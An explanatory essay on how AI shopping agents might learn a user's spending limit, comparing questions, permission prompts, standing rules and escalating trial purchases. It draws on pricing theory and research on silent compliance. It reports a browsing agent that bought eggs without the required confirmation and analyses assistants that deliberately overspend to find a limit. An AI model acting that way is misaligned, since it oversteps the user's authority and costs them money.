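# Learning People's Preferences When Each Question or Trial Costs Them Something

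## What does it cost a person when an AI learns their limits?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail that a system can choose for them. A film recommender collects ratings, and a travel site asks about dates and budgets. Software agents can log in to a person's accounts and buy things as well as give advice, so they also need to learn what the person will let them do without checking first.

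A person's *limit* is the point past which they mind what the AI does. An action past that limit is a *crossing*. An *objection* is anything the person says or does that shows a crossing has happened, such as a complaint, a cancelled order or a changed password. Not every crossing leads to an objection, because people sometimes mind but keep quiet.

An AI that does not know a person's limit can ask a *question* and wait for the answer before it acts, or it can *probe*, which means taking an action partly to learn from the person's reaction where the limit is. A question takes some of the person's attention whatever the answer is. A probe within the limit takes nothing extra from the person and gets something done for them, but a probe past the limit harms them before the AI can learn from their reaction.

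An AI that crosses a person's limit isn't always testing it. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler walked away from the computer and a few minutes later got an alert from a credit card app. Operator had bought the eggs for $31.43, of which $13.19 was for eggs and the rest for delivery, a tip and fees. When Fowler complained, OpenAI replied that Operator had made a mistake, since its safeguards require a confirmation before any purchase. Nothing in the story suggests that Operator bought the eggs to find out how Fowler would react.

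### Four ways to learn a spending limit

Suppose a household assistant orders groceries, cleaning supplies and spare parts, and has to learn the largest purchase it may make without checking, somewhere between $0 and $100. A single fixed limit is a simplification, since Fowler's limit depended at least as much on the task (finding eggs, not buying them) as on the price. But it is enough to show who bears which burdens.

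The assistant could not start from a sensible default, because people differ too much. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reported a survey of 2,026 US adults in which half were uncomfortable with an AI agent using their card details to complete a purchase they had requested, including 65% of Boomers and 34% of Millennials. The survey came from SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. The results suggest that many people's limit starts out close to zero, although the question was about card details rather than amounts, so it did not measure anyone's limit in dollars.

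An assistant can look for a person's spending limit by spending $20, watching for a reaction, and spending a little more next time if none comes. This does the person no harm until a purchase exceeds the limit, when they have paid for something they did not agree to and have to undo it, which can be hard. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a hypothetical case in which a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 and not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. These records may all be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the instruction.

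The bank may not help either. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, argues that banks hold a customer responsible for an agent's purchases once the customer has authorised it to act. Painter has a commercial interest in this claim, so it deserves some scepticism. Still, as of November 2026 Kiplinger listed American Express as the only card provider offering protection against an AI's mistaken purchases.

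The assistant could instead send a *permission prompt* before every purchase, asking the person to approve or refuse it. If the person reads each prompt properly, the assistant never crosses a limit. At four purchases a week and 20 seconds a prompt, the person would spend a bit over an hour a year on prompts, and the interruptions could also disrupt their other work. Fowler, who was upset that Operator had bought eggs without asking, also named its constant pauses to ask for information as one of its biggest limitations. The assistant also learns less from prompts than one might expect, because someone who refuses a $45 blender may simply not want a blender and have no objection to spending $45.

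An AI can ask about the limit more directly by describing an imagined purchase, as in "Would you mind if I spent $50 on household supplies without checking?" If the answers are accurate, it can find the limit to the nearest dollar with seven such questions, each halving the remaining range, and without spending any money. But the person has to predict how they would feel, and someone who accepts an imagined $50 purchase might be annoyed by a real charge of $35.

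Finally, the person can give a *standing rule*, an advance instruction that covers a whole class of actions, such as "spend up to $30 without checking". A minister's speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) describes two payment companies already building for this: Visa has a service that lets approved agents buy within spending limits, and Mastercard has one with controls that the consumer sets. The person only has to think about a rule once, but then they live with any error in it. If they said $30 and their real limit is $60, the assistant will hold back on purchases they would gladly have left to it. If their real limit is $15, the assistant will exceed it with their permission, which makes it awkward for them to complain. Permissions can also become outdated. Luitel points out that an authorisation from weeks ago can let a checkout go through today, even when today's instruction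 is only to search.

### Three costs, and which of them a learner counts

An AI learning a person's limits can burden them by asking questions, by crossing a limit and leaving them to correct the mistake, or by being too cautious to give useful help. All three burdens appear in Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described an email assistant called LookOut. LookOut read the message a user had open, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then either did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

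Horvitz gave each combination of what the system did and what the user wanted a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the user. The user is worse off if the system acts when they want nothing, or does nothing when they want help. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than doing what the user wanted. The utilities also depend on circumstances, so an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in other work, and a missed chance to help is worse when they are in a hurry. Users of LookOut could set the utilities themselves, or instead directly set the probabilities at which it would ask or act.

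Lost help is the easiest of these costs to overlook, because a purchase that didn't happen triggers no card alert. If an assistant settles on a $10 limit for someone whose actual limit is $60, the person may never object, but they do all the shopping between $10 and $60 themselves. A developer who judged the assistant by its complaint rate would think it was doing very well.

Engineers tend to overlook the other two costs for a different reason, which is how they usually state the learning problem. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm picks which examples a person should label, usually with the aim of getting an accurate estimate from as few labels as possible. For the household assistant, the aim would be to make the expected gap between the estimated limit and the true limit as small as possible after, say, five observations. Suppose each observation is a real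 purchase, and every limit from $0 to $100 seems equally likely. The best first purchase is then a $50 item, because either reaction rules out half the range. A person whose limit is $15 now has to send that item back, but the algorithm counts their reaction as one data point, worth exactly as much as a "no" to a question about an imaginary $50 purchase.

The error in the final estimate reflects some of what happens to the person afterwards: they lose help if the estimate is too low, and the assistant crosses their limits more often if it is too high. But nothing accounts for what the person went through while the assistant was forming the estimate, except perhaps a cap on the number of questions. Such a cap counts a question that takes two seconds to answer the same as one that interrupts dinner.

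Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, make a similar criticism of assistants that choose questions by information gain (how much an answer is expected to reduce the AI's uncertainty). They point out that this measure ignores both the differing costs of questions and the effect of the answer on the task. In their model, the assistant shares the user's reward, which is the value of the final result minus a cost function that the user can configure. The function covers reading questions, writing answers and receiving a wrong action. The assistant can also learn from a correction after it has acted, which they say earlier work on clarifying questions generally left out. The same cost function therefore applies whether the assistant asks a question or tries an action to learn from the user's response.

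### What an answer is worth

Estimating how much a question burdens a person only helps if the AI can compare that burden with the benefit of asking. The usual measure of this benefit is the *value of information*, which is the person's expected utility from the AI's best choice after it has an answer, minus their expected utility from its best choice now.

The idea comes from the economics of sampling. In 1961 Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, analysed when gathering more data before a decision is worthwhile, and Ronald Howard developed the theory further in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. In the standard business case, the firm that makes the decision also pays for the sample, so it has good reason to limit the expense. When an AI learns someone's limits, the AI gets the information but the person bears the burden of providing it, so the designer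 has to make the AI take that burden into account.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to assistants built on language models. For a question q with possible answers y, their formula amounts to:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(beliefs after y) − V(current beliefs)

Here p(y) is the probability the AI gives to answer y, the sum runs over all possible answers, and V is the expected utility of the best action under a given set of beliefs. The AI subtracts c, the cost of the question to the user, and asks only if the result is positive. Before that subtraction the value cannot be negative, because the AI can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

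Take a $40 purchase. If $40 is within the person's limit, having the assistant make the purchase is worth $10 to them in saved time. If it is past the limit, they lose $30 in hassle and annoyance. Leaving the item alone is worth $0. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that $40 is within the limit. Buying now has an expected utility of 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $30 = −$2, so the best choice now is to leave it, for $0. After a truthful answer, the assistant buys in the 70% of cases where that is fine and holds off in the rest, for an expected 0.7 × $10 = $7. The value of information is therefore $7. Other starting points give quite different results:

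| Chance that $40 is within the limit | Loss if it is not | Best choice now | Expected utility now | Expected utility after a truthful answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $30 | Leave it | $0.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| 95% | $30 | Buy | $8.00 | $9.50 | $1.50 |
| 99% | $30 | Buy | $9.60 | $9.90 | $0.30 |
| 70% | $2 | Buy | $6.40 | $7.00 | $0.60 |

The assistant is equally unsure in the two rows that start at 70%, and an answer would remove the same amount of uncertainty in each. But the answer is worth $7 when a crossing is expensive and 60 cents when a crossing is easy to put right. If a question costs the person $1, the assistant should ask in the first case and buy without asking in the second. With the $30 loss and the $1 question, the assistant should leave the item alone if the chance that it is acceptable is below 10%, ask if the chance is between 10% and about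 97%, and buy if it is higher. These are the two thresholds that Horvitz derived for LookOut, with dollars in place of utilities.

The arithmetic assumes that people answer correctly. If the person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the $7 falls to $5.40.

It also covers only one purchase, while a limit applies to many. Suppose 20 such $40 purchases will come up over the year, with the $30 loss and the 70% chance as before. The first purchase alone has an expected utility of −$2, so the assistant should skip it. But if the person reliably objects when a limit is crossed, the first purchase also shows whether the other 19 would be welcome. There is a 70% chance of 20 welcome purchases, worth $200 in total, and a 30% chance of a single $30 loss, after which the assistant stops. The expected total is $131. The first purchase therefore acts as a probe, which is why Nguyen-Hien and colleagues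 assign a value of information to actions as well as to questions. Asking first, at a cost of $1, would raise the expected total to $139.

The expected total for the probe depends heavily on whether the person objects when they mind a purchase. If they mind every time and never say so, the assistant treats their silence as consent and makes all 20 purchases. If each purchase that crosses their limit costs them $30, the expected total is then −$40, and they would have been better off with an assistant that bought nothing.

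## How many crossings does it take to find a limit by raising the level until someone objects?

The $40 purchase was a single probe at a price already on the list. An assistant that knows only that the limit is between $0 and $100 also has to decide which amounts to try, and in what order. The obvious plan is an *escalating probe*, in which the assistant raises the amount a little each time until the person objects. The size of the steps mostly determines the number of crossings and how long the process takes.

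For now, suppose the person objects at once to every purchase above their limit and never to one below it. Suppose also that the assistant can find something useful to buy at any price it tests, which won't always be possible with a real shopping list.

### Trading crossings for probes

In whole dollars, the limit has 101 possible values. If the assistant starts at $1 and goes up a dollar at a time, it crosses the limit at most once, and only by a dollar. But someone with a limit of $99 has to wait through 100 purchases before the assistant finds it. At four purchases a week, that takes almost half a year, and in that time they do most of their larger shopping themselves.

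Binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, is much quicker and takes at most seven probes, the same as with questions. But it can cross a low limit several times. If someone's limit is $5, the assistant makes purchases of $50, $25, $12 and $6, all of them crossings, before it tries anything they would accept. If their limit is $0, it makes six purchases, and they mind every one.

A well-known puzzle covers the cases in between. *Two eggs any style* (Parks and Wills, 2022) describes the task as finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, using as few drops as possible and with only a few eggs to break. Here, a floor represents an amount of money and a broken egg represents a crossing. With one egg, the only method sure to work is to try each floor in turn, starting from the bottom. A second egg greatly reduces the number of drops needed.

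Say the assistant may cross the limit twice and wants to finish within T probes. If the person objects to the first probe, one crossing is left, so the assistant has to go back to $1 and climb a dollar at a time with its remaining T − 1 probes. Those probes cover every amount below the first one only if the first one was no higher than $T. If the person doesn't object, the assistant still has two crossings and T − 1 probes, so by the same argument it can go up by another T − 1 dollars, then by T − 2, and so on. The most it can cover is

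T + (T − 1) + … + 1 = T(T + 1)/2

Thirteen probes cover $91 and fourteen cover $105, so a range of $100 needs fourteen. *An analysis of a bounded resource search puzzle* solves the same formula for the number of probes, giving (√(1 + 8n) − 1)/2, where n is the number of levels. For n = 100, this is 13.65, which rounds up to 14.

The assistant would try $14, $27, $39, $50, $60, $69 and so on, with each jump a dollar smaller than the last. A person with a $60 limit doesn't object until $69. The assistant then drops back to $61, and the person objects again. The assistant now knows the limit after seven probes, two of which went over it, by $9 and $1.

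The argument extends to any number of crossings. Papadopoulos (2026), in *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem*, gives the number of levels that T probes can cover with K crossings as

E(T, K) = C(T, 1) + C(T, 2) + … + C(T, K)

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from T. For 100 levels it works out like this:

| Crossings allowed | Most probes needed | Probes saved by the last crossing |
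|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 14 | 86 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 1 |

A sixth crossing saves nothing, so plain binary search crosses some people's limits more often than even a seven-probe search needs to.

Which row is best depends on how much a crossing costs relative to a probe. Suppose each crossing costs $30, as in the earlier example, and each probe costs the person $1 in help that the assistant holds back while it is learning. The climb then costs at most $130, the two-crossing search at most $74, and the three-crossing search at most $99. With probes at $1, the climb is best only when a crossing costs more than $86.

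Parks and Wills also solve a version in which the supply of eggs returns to its original number whenever one survives a drop. With two eggs, eight drops then cover 87 floors instead of 36. This version might be closer to how people behave if a welcome purchase makes up for an earlier bad one, but that is a guess the paper does not address.

### Climbing in smaller and smaller steps

The egg puzzle counts every drop the same, which makes it a poor fit for shopping. If a person's limit is $60, an assistant that stays at $1 for a month leaves nearly all the useful shopping undone, while one that stays at $59 leaves almost none. A better measure is *regret*, the total loss over all rounds compared with knowing the limit from the start.

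Much of the theory of regret for this kind of search comes from pricing. A seller repeatedly offers the same item, at prices between 0 and 1, to buyers who share one hidden valuation v. The seller loses v − p if the price p is at or below v, because the buyer would have paid more, and loses all of v if p is higher, because there is no sale. A price slightly above v therefore loses the seller much more than one slightly below it. Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton worked out how to search under these conditions in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), which the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits with starting research on learning from posted prices.

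Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2019), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, set out the method, known as cautious search, in a form that is easy to follow by hand. It runs in phases. Within a phase the price climbs by a fixed step until a buyer refuses or the climb reaches the top of the remaining range. The next phase starts from the last accepted price, and its step is the square of the old one, measured as a fraction of the full range: 1/2, then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256. With a range of $100 and a limit of $60, an assistant using this method would do the following:

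| Phase | Step | Amounts tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $50 | No objection |
| 2 | $25 | $75 | Objection, $15 over |
| 3 | $6.25 | $56.25, $62.50 | Objection at $62.50, $2.50 over |
| 4 | 39 cents | $56.64, $57.03, and so on up to $60.16 | Objection at $60.16, 16 cents over |

The search stops once the remaining range is smaller than the full range divided by T, the total number of purchases. At four purchases a week, T is 208 for a year, so the remaining range must be smaller than 48 cents. The assistant gets there after 14 probes and three crossings, then uses $59.77 as its ceiling for the other 194 purchases.

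Each phase ends at its first objection, so there can't be more crossings than phases. And because of the squaring, the steps shrink so fast that very few phases are enough: four for about 250 purchases, five for about 65,000, and six for over four billion. This is what it means for crossings to grow as log log T. (The base-2 logarithm of 65,536 is 16, and the logarithm of 16 is 4.)

Shrinking the steps even faster would mean fewer phases but larger losses in the later ones. A proof in *Learning in repeated auctions* (2021), by Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, makes the reason fairly clear. At the start of phase 4, the limit lies within a $6.25 range and the step is 39 cents, so the climb takes at most 16 purchases. Each is priced at most $6.25 below the limit, so the total shortfall is at most 16 × $6.25 = $100. Every later phase has the same ceiling, because the number of steps grows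 exactly as fast as the range shrinks. The refused sale at the end adds at most another $100. If the search cubed the step instead, the number of steps would grow faster than the range shrank, and the total shortfall would increase from phase to phase.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the total regret at 3 ln ln T + 8, in units of the top price. For 208 purchases this is about 13, or $1,300. The bound has to hold for every possible limit, and it is loose. A seller facing the $60 valuation in the worked example would lose about $255 over the year, $180 of it on the three refused sales.

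Binary search usually needs fewer probes than cautious search, but more of them can be crossings. This can happen when the limit is at or just above an amount the assistant has already tried. If the limit is exactly $50, binary search tries $50 and then seven higher amounts before it gets within 48 cents of the limit, and the person objects to all seven. Cautious search crosses three times, at $75, $56.25 and $50.39. Over 65,000 purchases, with a correspondingly finer target, binary search crosses fifteen times and cautious search crosses four times. Binary search's regret can therefore grow as log T, which Nedelec and colleagues call exponentially worse than log log T.

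The two-crossing search from the egg puzzle crosses the limit even less often than cautious search, but it works its way up from the bottom, so many of its purchases are far below the limit. Cautious search does most of its climbing when it is already close. This difference matters much more over thousands of purchases than over a year of household shopping. With a $60 valuation, the two-crossing search would cost the seller about $230, slightly less than cautious search, partly because $60 is a whole number of dollars.

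### When a larger overshoot hurts more

To the seller, a refused sale costs the same whether the price was $61 or $99. A person with a $60 limit would presumably mind the $99 purchase more. If the harm is proportional to the overshoot, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Limit of $5 | Limit of $60 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb by $1 | 6 probes, 1 crossing, $1 over in total | 61 probes, 1 crossing, $1 over |
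| Two-crossing search | 7 probes, 2 crossings, $10 over | 7 probes, 2 crossings, $10 over |
| Binary search | 7 probes, 4 crossings, $73 over | 7 probes, 3 crossings, $18 over |
| Cautious search | 16 probes, 4 crossings, $66 over | 14 probes, 3 crossings, $18 over |

Cautious search tries $50 first and then $25, and both amounts cross the limit of a person who objects to anything above $5. If low limits are as common as Bacudo's survey suggests, the first trial would cross many people's limits.

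The first step can be changed without affecting the log log T growth, which comes from the squaring. Its size adds only a constant amount. With a first step of $10, a tenth of the range, the second step is a hundredth of the range, or $1. This version finds a $5 limit to the nearest dollar in seven probes, crossing it twice by a total of $6. A $60 limit takes eight probes, with two crossings that total $11. For a household assistant, this seems clearly better than the textbook version.

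Leng and Kempe (2023), in *Binary Search with Distance-Dependent Costs*, study the general problem, in which each guess costs more the further it is from the right answer. They prove that when overshooting and undershooting by the same amount cost the same, binary search costs at most four times as much as the best possible strategy. This bound depends on the symmetry. They note that if low guesses were almost free and high ones always expensive, climbing step by step would do much better than binary search.

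When overshooting and undershooting carry different penalties, including ones that grow with the square or cube of the overshoot, Leng and Kempe give an algorithm that computes the best sequence of guesses in advance. The designer has to supply both penalty curves, though, and nobody has good ones for a person's annoyance. In their model, as in real probing, the searcher can't tell how large a penalty a guess has incurred until the answer is known. An objection to a $75 purchase shows that the limit is below $75, but not whether the assistant was $1 or $70 over. In practice the person's tone would often give a clue, but none of these methods use it.

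These totals all assume that the harm from one crossing is limited. The regret bound for cautious search, for example, counts each refused sale as a loss of at most the top price. But a purchase that empties an account the day before rent is due could outweigh the benefit of hundreds of well-judged ones. If that can happen, the assistant needs a method that avoids crossings altogether.

### A seller's loss and a person's loss

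In the pricing model, the seller who learns from a refusal also loses the sale, like the firm that pays for its own sample, and the buyer just walks away. When an assistant probes for a person's limit, the person bears the loss, so the regret calculation protects them only if the designer includes their loss in it.

A buyer can turn down a posted price before any money moves, so it resembles a permission prompt more than a probe. Refusing a prompt takes a few seconds rather than a trip to the post office. A designer could therefore use the same sequence of amounts in prompts, with much less trouble for people with low limits. As with the $45 blender, though, a refusal may be about the item and not the amount.

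The comparison with the seller holds better when the ceiling is too low. If the purchases a household needs are spread fairly evenly across prices, it loses about twice as much help with a ceiling $20 too low as with one $10 too low, which matches the pattern in the seller's case.

The search assumes a single fixed limit. If the limit depends on things the assistant can see, such as the type of product, the search still works but is slower. *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* (Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) reviews pricing research in which the best regret guarantee for a valuation that depends on d visible features grows as d log log T, so the bound is roughly ten times as large for ten features as for one.

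Hidden causes of variation increase regret far more. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that when a buyer's valuation varies at random among a few values the seller can't see, and there are at least three of them, no method can guarantee regret that grows significantly more slowly than √T unless the seller has further information. A person's limit might vary in a similar way, depending on how their month is going. Between 208 purchases and 65,000, √T grows about eighteenfold, while log log T grows by about a third.

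Searching for the limit might also change it. Parks and Wills assume that an egg that survives a drop is as good as new, but a person who has just returned two unwanted parcels may put up with less than before. The $50 purchase they accepted last month would then no longer show that $50 is fine.

### Late, missing and false objections

An objection is useful only if it arrives before the next probe. Suppose the person checks their spending only on a monthly card statement. An assistant that makes four purchases a week, each $1 larger than the one before, will make about 17 purchases over the limit before it hears an objection to the first, and the last will be about $17 over. Waiting a month between increases would fix this, but reaching $60 would then take five years.

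A missing objection is worse than a late one. Suppose the person's limit is again $60, and they mind the $75 purchase but are too busy to say so. Cautious search treats $75 as acceptable and tries $81.25, where the person objects, and then $75.39, where they object again. The remaining range is now 39 cents wide, so the search stops and the assistant uses $75 as its ceiling for the rest of the year. The method has no way to lower a ceiling that the person once seemed to accept, so objecting to later $75 purchases would have no effect.

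Kalupahana and colleagues design a search that tolerates up to C such errors. It halves the range like binary search, but before each halving it tests both ends of the current range again. If the person accepts the top or refuses the bottom, some reaction must have been wrong, so the search backs up to the previous, wider range. If C is known, then once the range is narrow enough, the search repeats the test at both ends until the range has passed C + 1 times. At most C of those passes can be due to errors, so the limit must be inside the range, and the search can settle at the bottom.

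The regret of this method grows as C + log T when C is known, and as C + log² T when it isn't. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2025 that C + log log T cannot be achieved, so a search that has to tolerate errors loses much of the advantage that cautious search had over binary search. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) covers wrong reactions and visible features together, with regret on the order of Cd + d² log T.

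Some loss is unavoidable with any fixed procedure, by a short argument adapted from Kalupahana and colleagues. Suppose one person has a limit of about $33 and another has a limit of about $67. If the second person's first C reactions happen to match those the first person would have given, the assistant treats the two identically for C rounds. In each of those rounds, it either crosses the first person's limit or stays far below the second's.

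People can also object to a purchase they don't mind. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) starts from the point that sellers have no prior reason to expect buyers to be truthful, and Nedelec and colleagues explain that a bidder who deals with the same seller repeatedly can gain by bidding low, because the seller uses past bids to set future minimum prices. A person has less to gain by misleading their own assistant, because the assistant does less for them if they understate their limit. But anyone who notices that the purchases get bigger each time they say nothing has a good reason to object early, at $40 for example, to stop the increases, and this hides the limit that escalation is meant to find.

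The checks that protect against wrong reactions also burden a person more than a seller. When the current range is correct, its top end is above the limit, so every test of the top end deliberately crosses the limit. A seller loses one more sale, but a household assistant would have to buy something at $61 for a person who has already objected to $61 to see whether they meant it, when it could ask them instead.

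## Does silence mean the person does not mind?

Cautious search, binary search and the egg-puzzle methods all treat silence as acceptance. This works only if people who mind nearly always say so, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

### How much one silence tells

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that a person minds $40 purchases. Suppose also that people who mind a purchase say so 40% of the time, and that people who don't mind never object. The assistant makes a $40 purchase and hears nothing.

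Out of 100 such people, 30 mind, and 18 of those 30 stay quiet. So do all 70 of the people who don't mind. That makes 88 silent people, of whom 18 mind, so the silence has lowered the chance from 30% to only about 20%. In general, if m is the starting chance that the person minds and r is the rate at which people who mind object, then after n silences the chance is

m(1 − r)ⁿ / (m(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − m)

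Three silences bring it down to about 8%, and five to about 3%.

With the earlier figures for a $40 purchase (a $10 gain if it is welcome and a $30 loss if it isn't), buying is better than not buying once the chance that the person minds is below 25%, so a single silence is enough for the assistant to start buying. This is the right choice on average, but each of the 18 silent people who mind would lose $600 over the next 20 purchases. If a $1 question would get a truthful answer, the assistant should keep asking until the person has stayed silent five times.

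The formula also assumes that the silences are independent, so that each purchase gives the person a fresh 40% chance of objecting. Real silences are rarely independent. Someone who never opens their card statement will miss the tenth purchase for the same reason they missed the first. Someone who hates complaining will probably keep quiet about later purchases too. And a person who didn't object to the first purchase may find it harder to object to the second, because they would have to explain their earlier silence.

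The table shows how much this matters. In each row, the starting chance that a person minds is 30%, and 40% of the people who mind object to the first purchase.

| How people who mind behave | Chance they mind after 1 silence | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each objects 40% of the time, independently | 20% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Half object 70% of the time, half 10% | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| 40% always object, 60% never do | 20% | 20% | 20% |

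In the bottom row, the assistant learns nothing more after the first silence. If it assumes the silences are independent, it will be almost certain after ten purchases that the person is happy, but it will be wrong about one silent person in five.

### Why people go along with things they mind

The 40% is made up for the example. Some experiments suggest that the real figure can be far lower, at least in person. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) wanted to know how freely people agree to police searches. Student experimenters at a university in the northeastern United States asked 209 participants to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". Another 194 people only imagined the request and predicted how they would respond.

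In the first of the two studies, 100 of 103 people handed over their phones. Of those who only imagined being asked, 28% said they would, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. The experimenters noted that 56 people gave up their phones without hesitating, 15 hesitated but said nothing, and 28 asked a question first, often just to check what the experimenter wanted them to do. Only two people voiced any unease or objection.

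The second study tested whether people refuse more often when told they can. Some participants heard that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment or their place in the study. Of these, 83% still handed over their phones, compared with 90% of those who heard only the request, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people had understood the message, since 81% of those who received it (including people who only imagined the request) said afterwards that they would not have been penalized for refusing. Sommers and Bohns conclude that the pressure to comply is social, because a refusal can imply that the other person is untrustworthy or has asked for something improper.

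Students were randomly assigned to face the real request or imagine it, so the two groups should have had similar preferences. Most of those who imagined it expected to refuse, which suggests that many who handed over their phones minded, though some probably didn't care. In the second study, 17 people who had given up their phones said that a reasonable person would not have. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024) also reports that participants in the earlier studies mostly complied while saying they would rather not have.

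The result has held up in follow-up experiments. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), experimenters asked to read the search history on people's phones. Of those who only imagined the request, 27% said they would agree, while 92% of those who faced it did agree. The gap remained when the request was to search a bag, and in a more representative sample whose members could earn money for accurate predictions. *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* (Greco, 2024), a Cornell University account of this work, reports an experiment in which 95% of people complied. Outsiders had guessed 44% on average, and people who had just faced the request guessed 67%. An assistant's designer who imagines being charged $75 and thinks "I would certainly complain" is likely to make the same mistake, and so to set r too high.

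### A yes can be weak evidence too

All these participants received a direct request and could have refused it. So the experiments raise a problem for learning preferences through questions as well as through probes.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 72% of people really minded, the same share that predicted they would refuse in the first study. Since 97% said yes, nearly everyone who minded must have said yes too. Hearing a yes would then lower the chance that a person minds from 72% to just under 72%, so it would give almost no information.

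The same thing can happen with the $40 purchase. A truthful answer was worth $7 to the person. If half of the people who mind say yes anyway, the answer is worth only $2.50, because the assistant now buys for 15 people in every 100 who didn't want it to. If more than about 78% of them say yes, the answer is worth nothing, and the assistant should leave the item alone whatever the person says. (This leaves out people who approve permission prompts without reading them, which weakens a yes further.)

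The 97% does not apply directly to software, though. Sommers and Bohns note that people agree less often to requests made by email or flyer than to requests made in person. People may also worry less about offending an assistant than about offending a student holding out a hand. Politeness probably keeps people quiet less often with an AI, but other causes of silence may matter more, such as not noticing a charge or thinking $12 isn't worth complaining about.

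Schlund and colleagues tested a simple way to make refusing easier. The experimenter gave people words for refusing, such as "I'd rather not", instead of just telling them that they could refuse. In both main experiments, this made people feel freer to refuse. Compliance was 70% with the words and 80% without them in the first experiment, and 78% and 83% in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the combined result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). If an assistant sent a ready-made "please don't buy things like this" button with each receipt, people would probably like having it, but this evidence suggests it might not produce many more objections.

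Researchers have also studied silence where nobody has asked permission, which is closer to what happens with a probe. Sommers and Bohns describe a study of sexually harassing questions in job interviews. Of the respondents who only imagined such an interview, 68% thought they would decline to answer at least one question, but none of the people who actually faced the questions declined. In another study, half of the respondents predicted they would confront someone who made a homophobic insult, and nobody did. Even ending a chat seems difficult. *Pandora's Box* (2021) summarises Harvard research on 932 conversations, which almost never ended when both people wanted them to and rarely ended when even one of them did.

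People do have some reason to take silence as agreement. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* examined how people respond to small everyday requests in several languages. Most of those who complied did so without speaking, while nearly all of those who refused said something. But the recordings don't show whether people minded, so someone who passed the salt resentfully counts as complying.

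### Does escalation move the limit?

Even if the person always objects when they mind, an escalating probe could give the wrong limit if its early steps change how they react to later ones.

Psychologists have studied something similar called the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a small request that most people accept makes them more likely to accept a larger one. Freedman and Fraser (1966) gave it that name in *Compliance without pressure*. In their best-known experiment, they asked householders in California to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in front of their homes. About 17% agreed when this was the first request they had received, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a small safe-driving sign.

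Later work found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), found a correlation of 0.17 between getting the first request and accepting the second, even under the best conditions. If half of all people accept the second request, this means that about 58% of those who got the first one accept, compared with 42% of those who didn't. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), a more recent meta-analysis, found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59), which would be roughly enough to raise acceptance from 50% to 67%.

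It is unclear how far this applies to shopping. Ferguson and colleagues included only requests for prosocial behaviour, such as helping, volunteering or giving to charity, and the 1984 analysis found that the technique needs a prosocial topic to work at all. Ferguson and colleagues also cite several meta-analyses that found the effect in the wider literature, which includes requests to take part in market research. Another difference is that people in these experiments actively agree to the first request, while an assistant's $14 purchase may get no response of any kind. My guess, if one has to be made, would be a small effect for purchases. <br>

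If the effect does occur, spacing the steps out might not remove it, since the 1984 analysis found that it didn't depend on the time between requests. Starting high has a different problem, because someone who refuses a large request becomes more likely to accept a smaller one. The same analysis found a correlation of 0.15 for this "door-in-the-face" technique, which worked only when the second request came soon after the first. Binary search similarly drops to $25 after an objection at $50, and a person who has just got their way may let the $25 purchase pass, although they would have objected to it on its own.

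These experiments count how often people say yes. If that number rises, people may have come to mind the larger request less, in which case their limit has moved. Or they may mind it as much as before but find it harder to refuse, in which case their limit has not changed and the assistant settles on requests above it. The assistant gets the same answers in both cases.

Even without social pressure, an escalating probe can overshoot the person's limit. Psychophysics, which studies how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has a similar procedure called the method of limits. *Overcoming pain thresholds with multilevel models* describes how it is used to find a pain threshold: a researcher gradually raises the intensity until the participant's answer changes from "not painful" to "painful". Its known weakness is habituation, which means that people may keep giving their previous answer after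 their perception has changed. *Spatial Frequency Integration During Active Perception* gives this as the reason many modern studies use other methods. Similarly, a person who has stayed silent through 40 of an assistant's purchases, each a dollar larger than the one before, may stay silent at the 41st out of habit.

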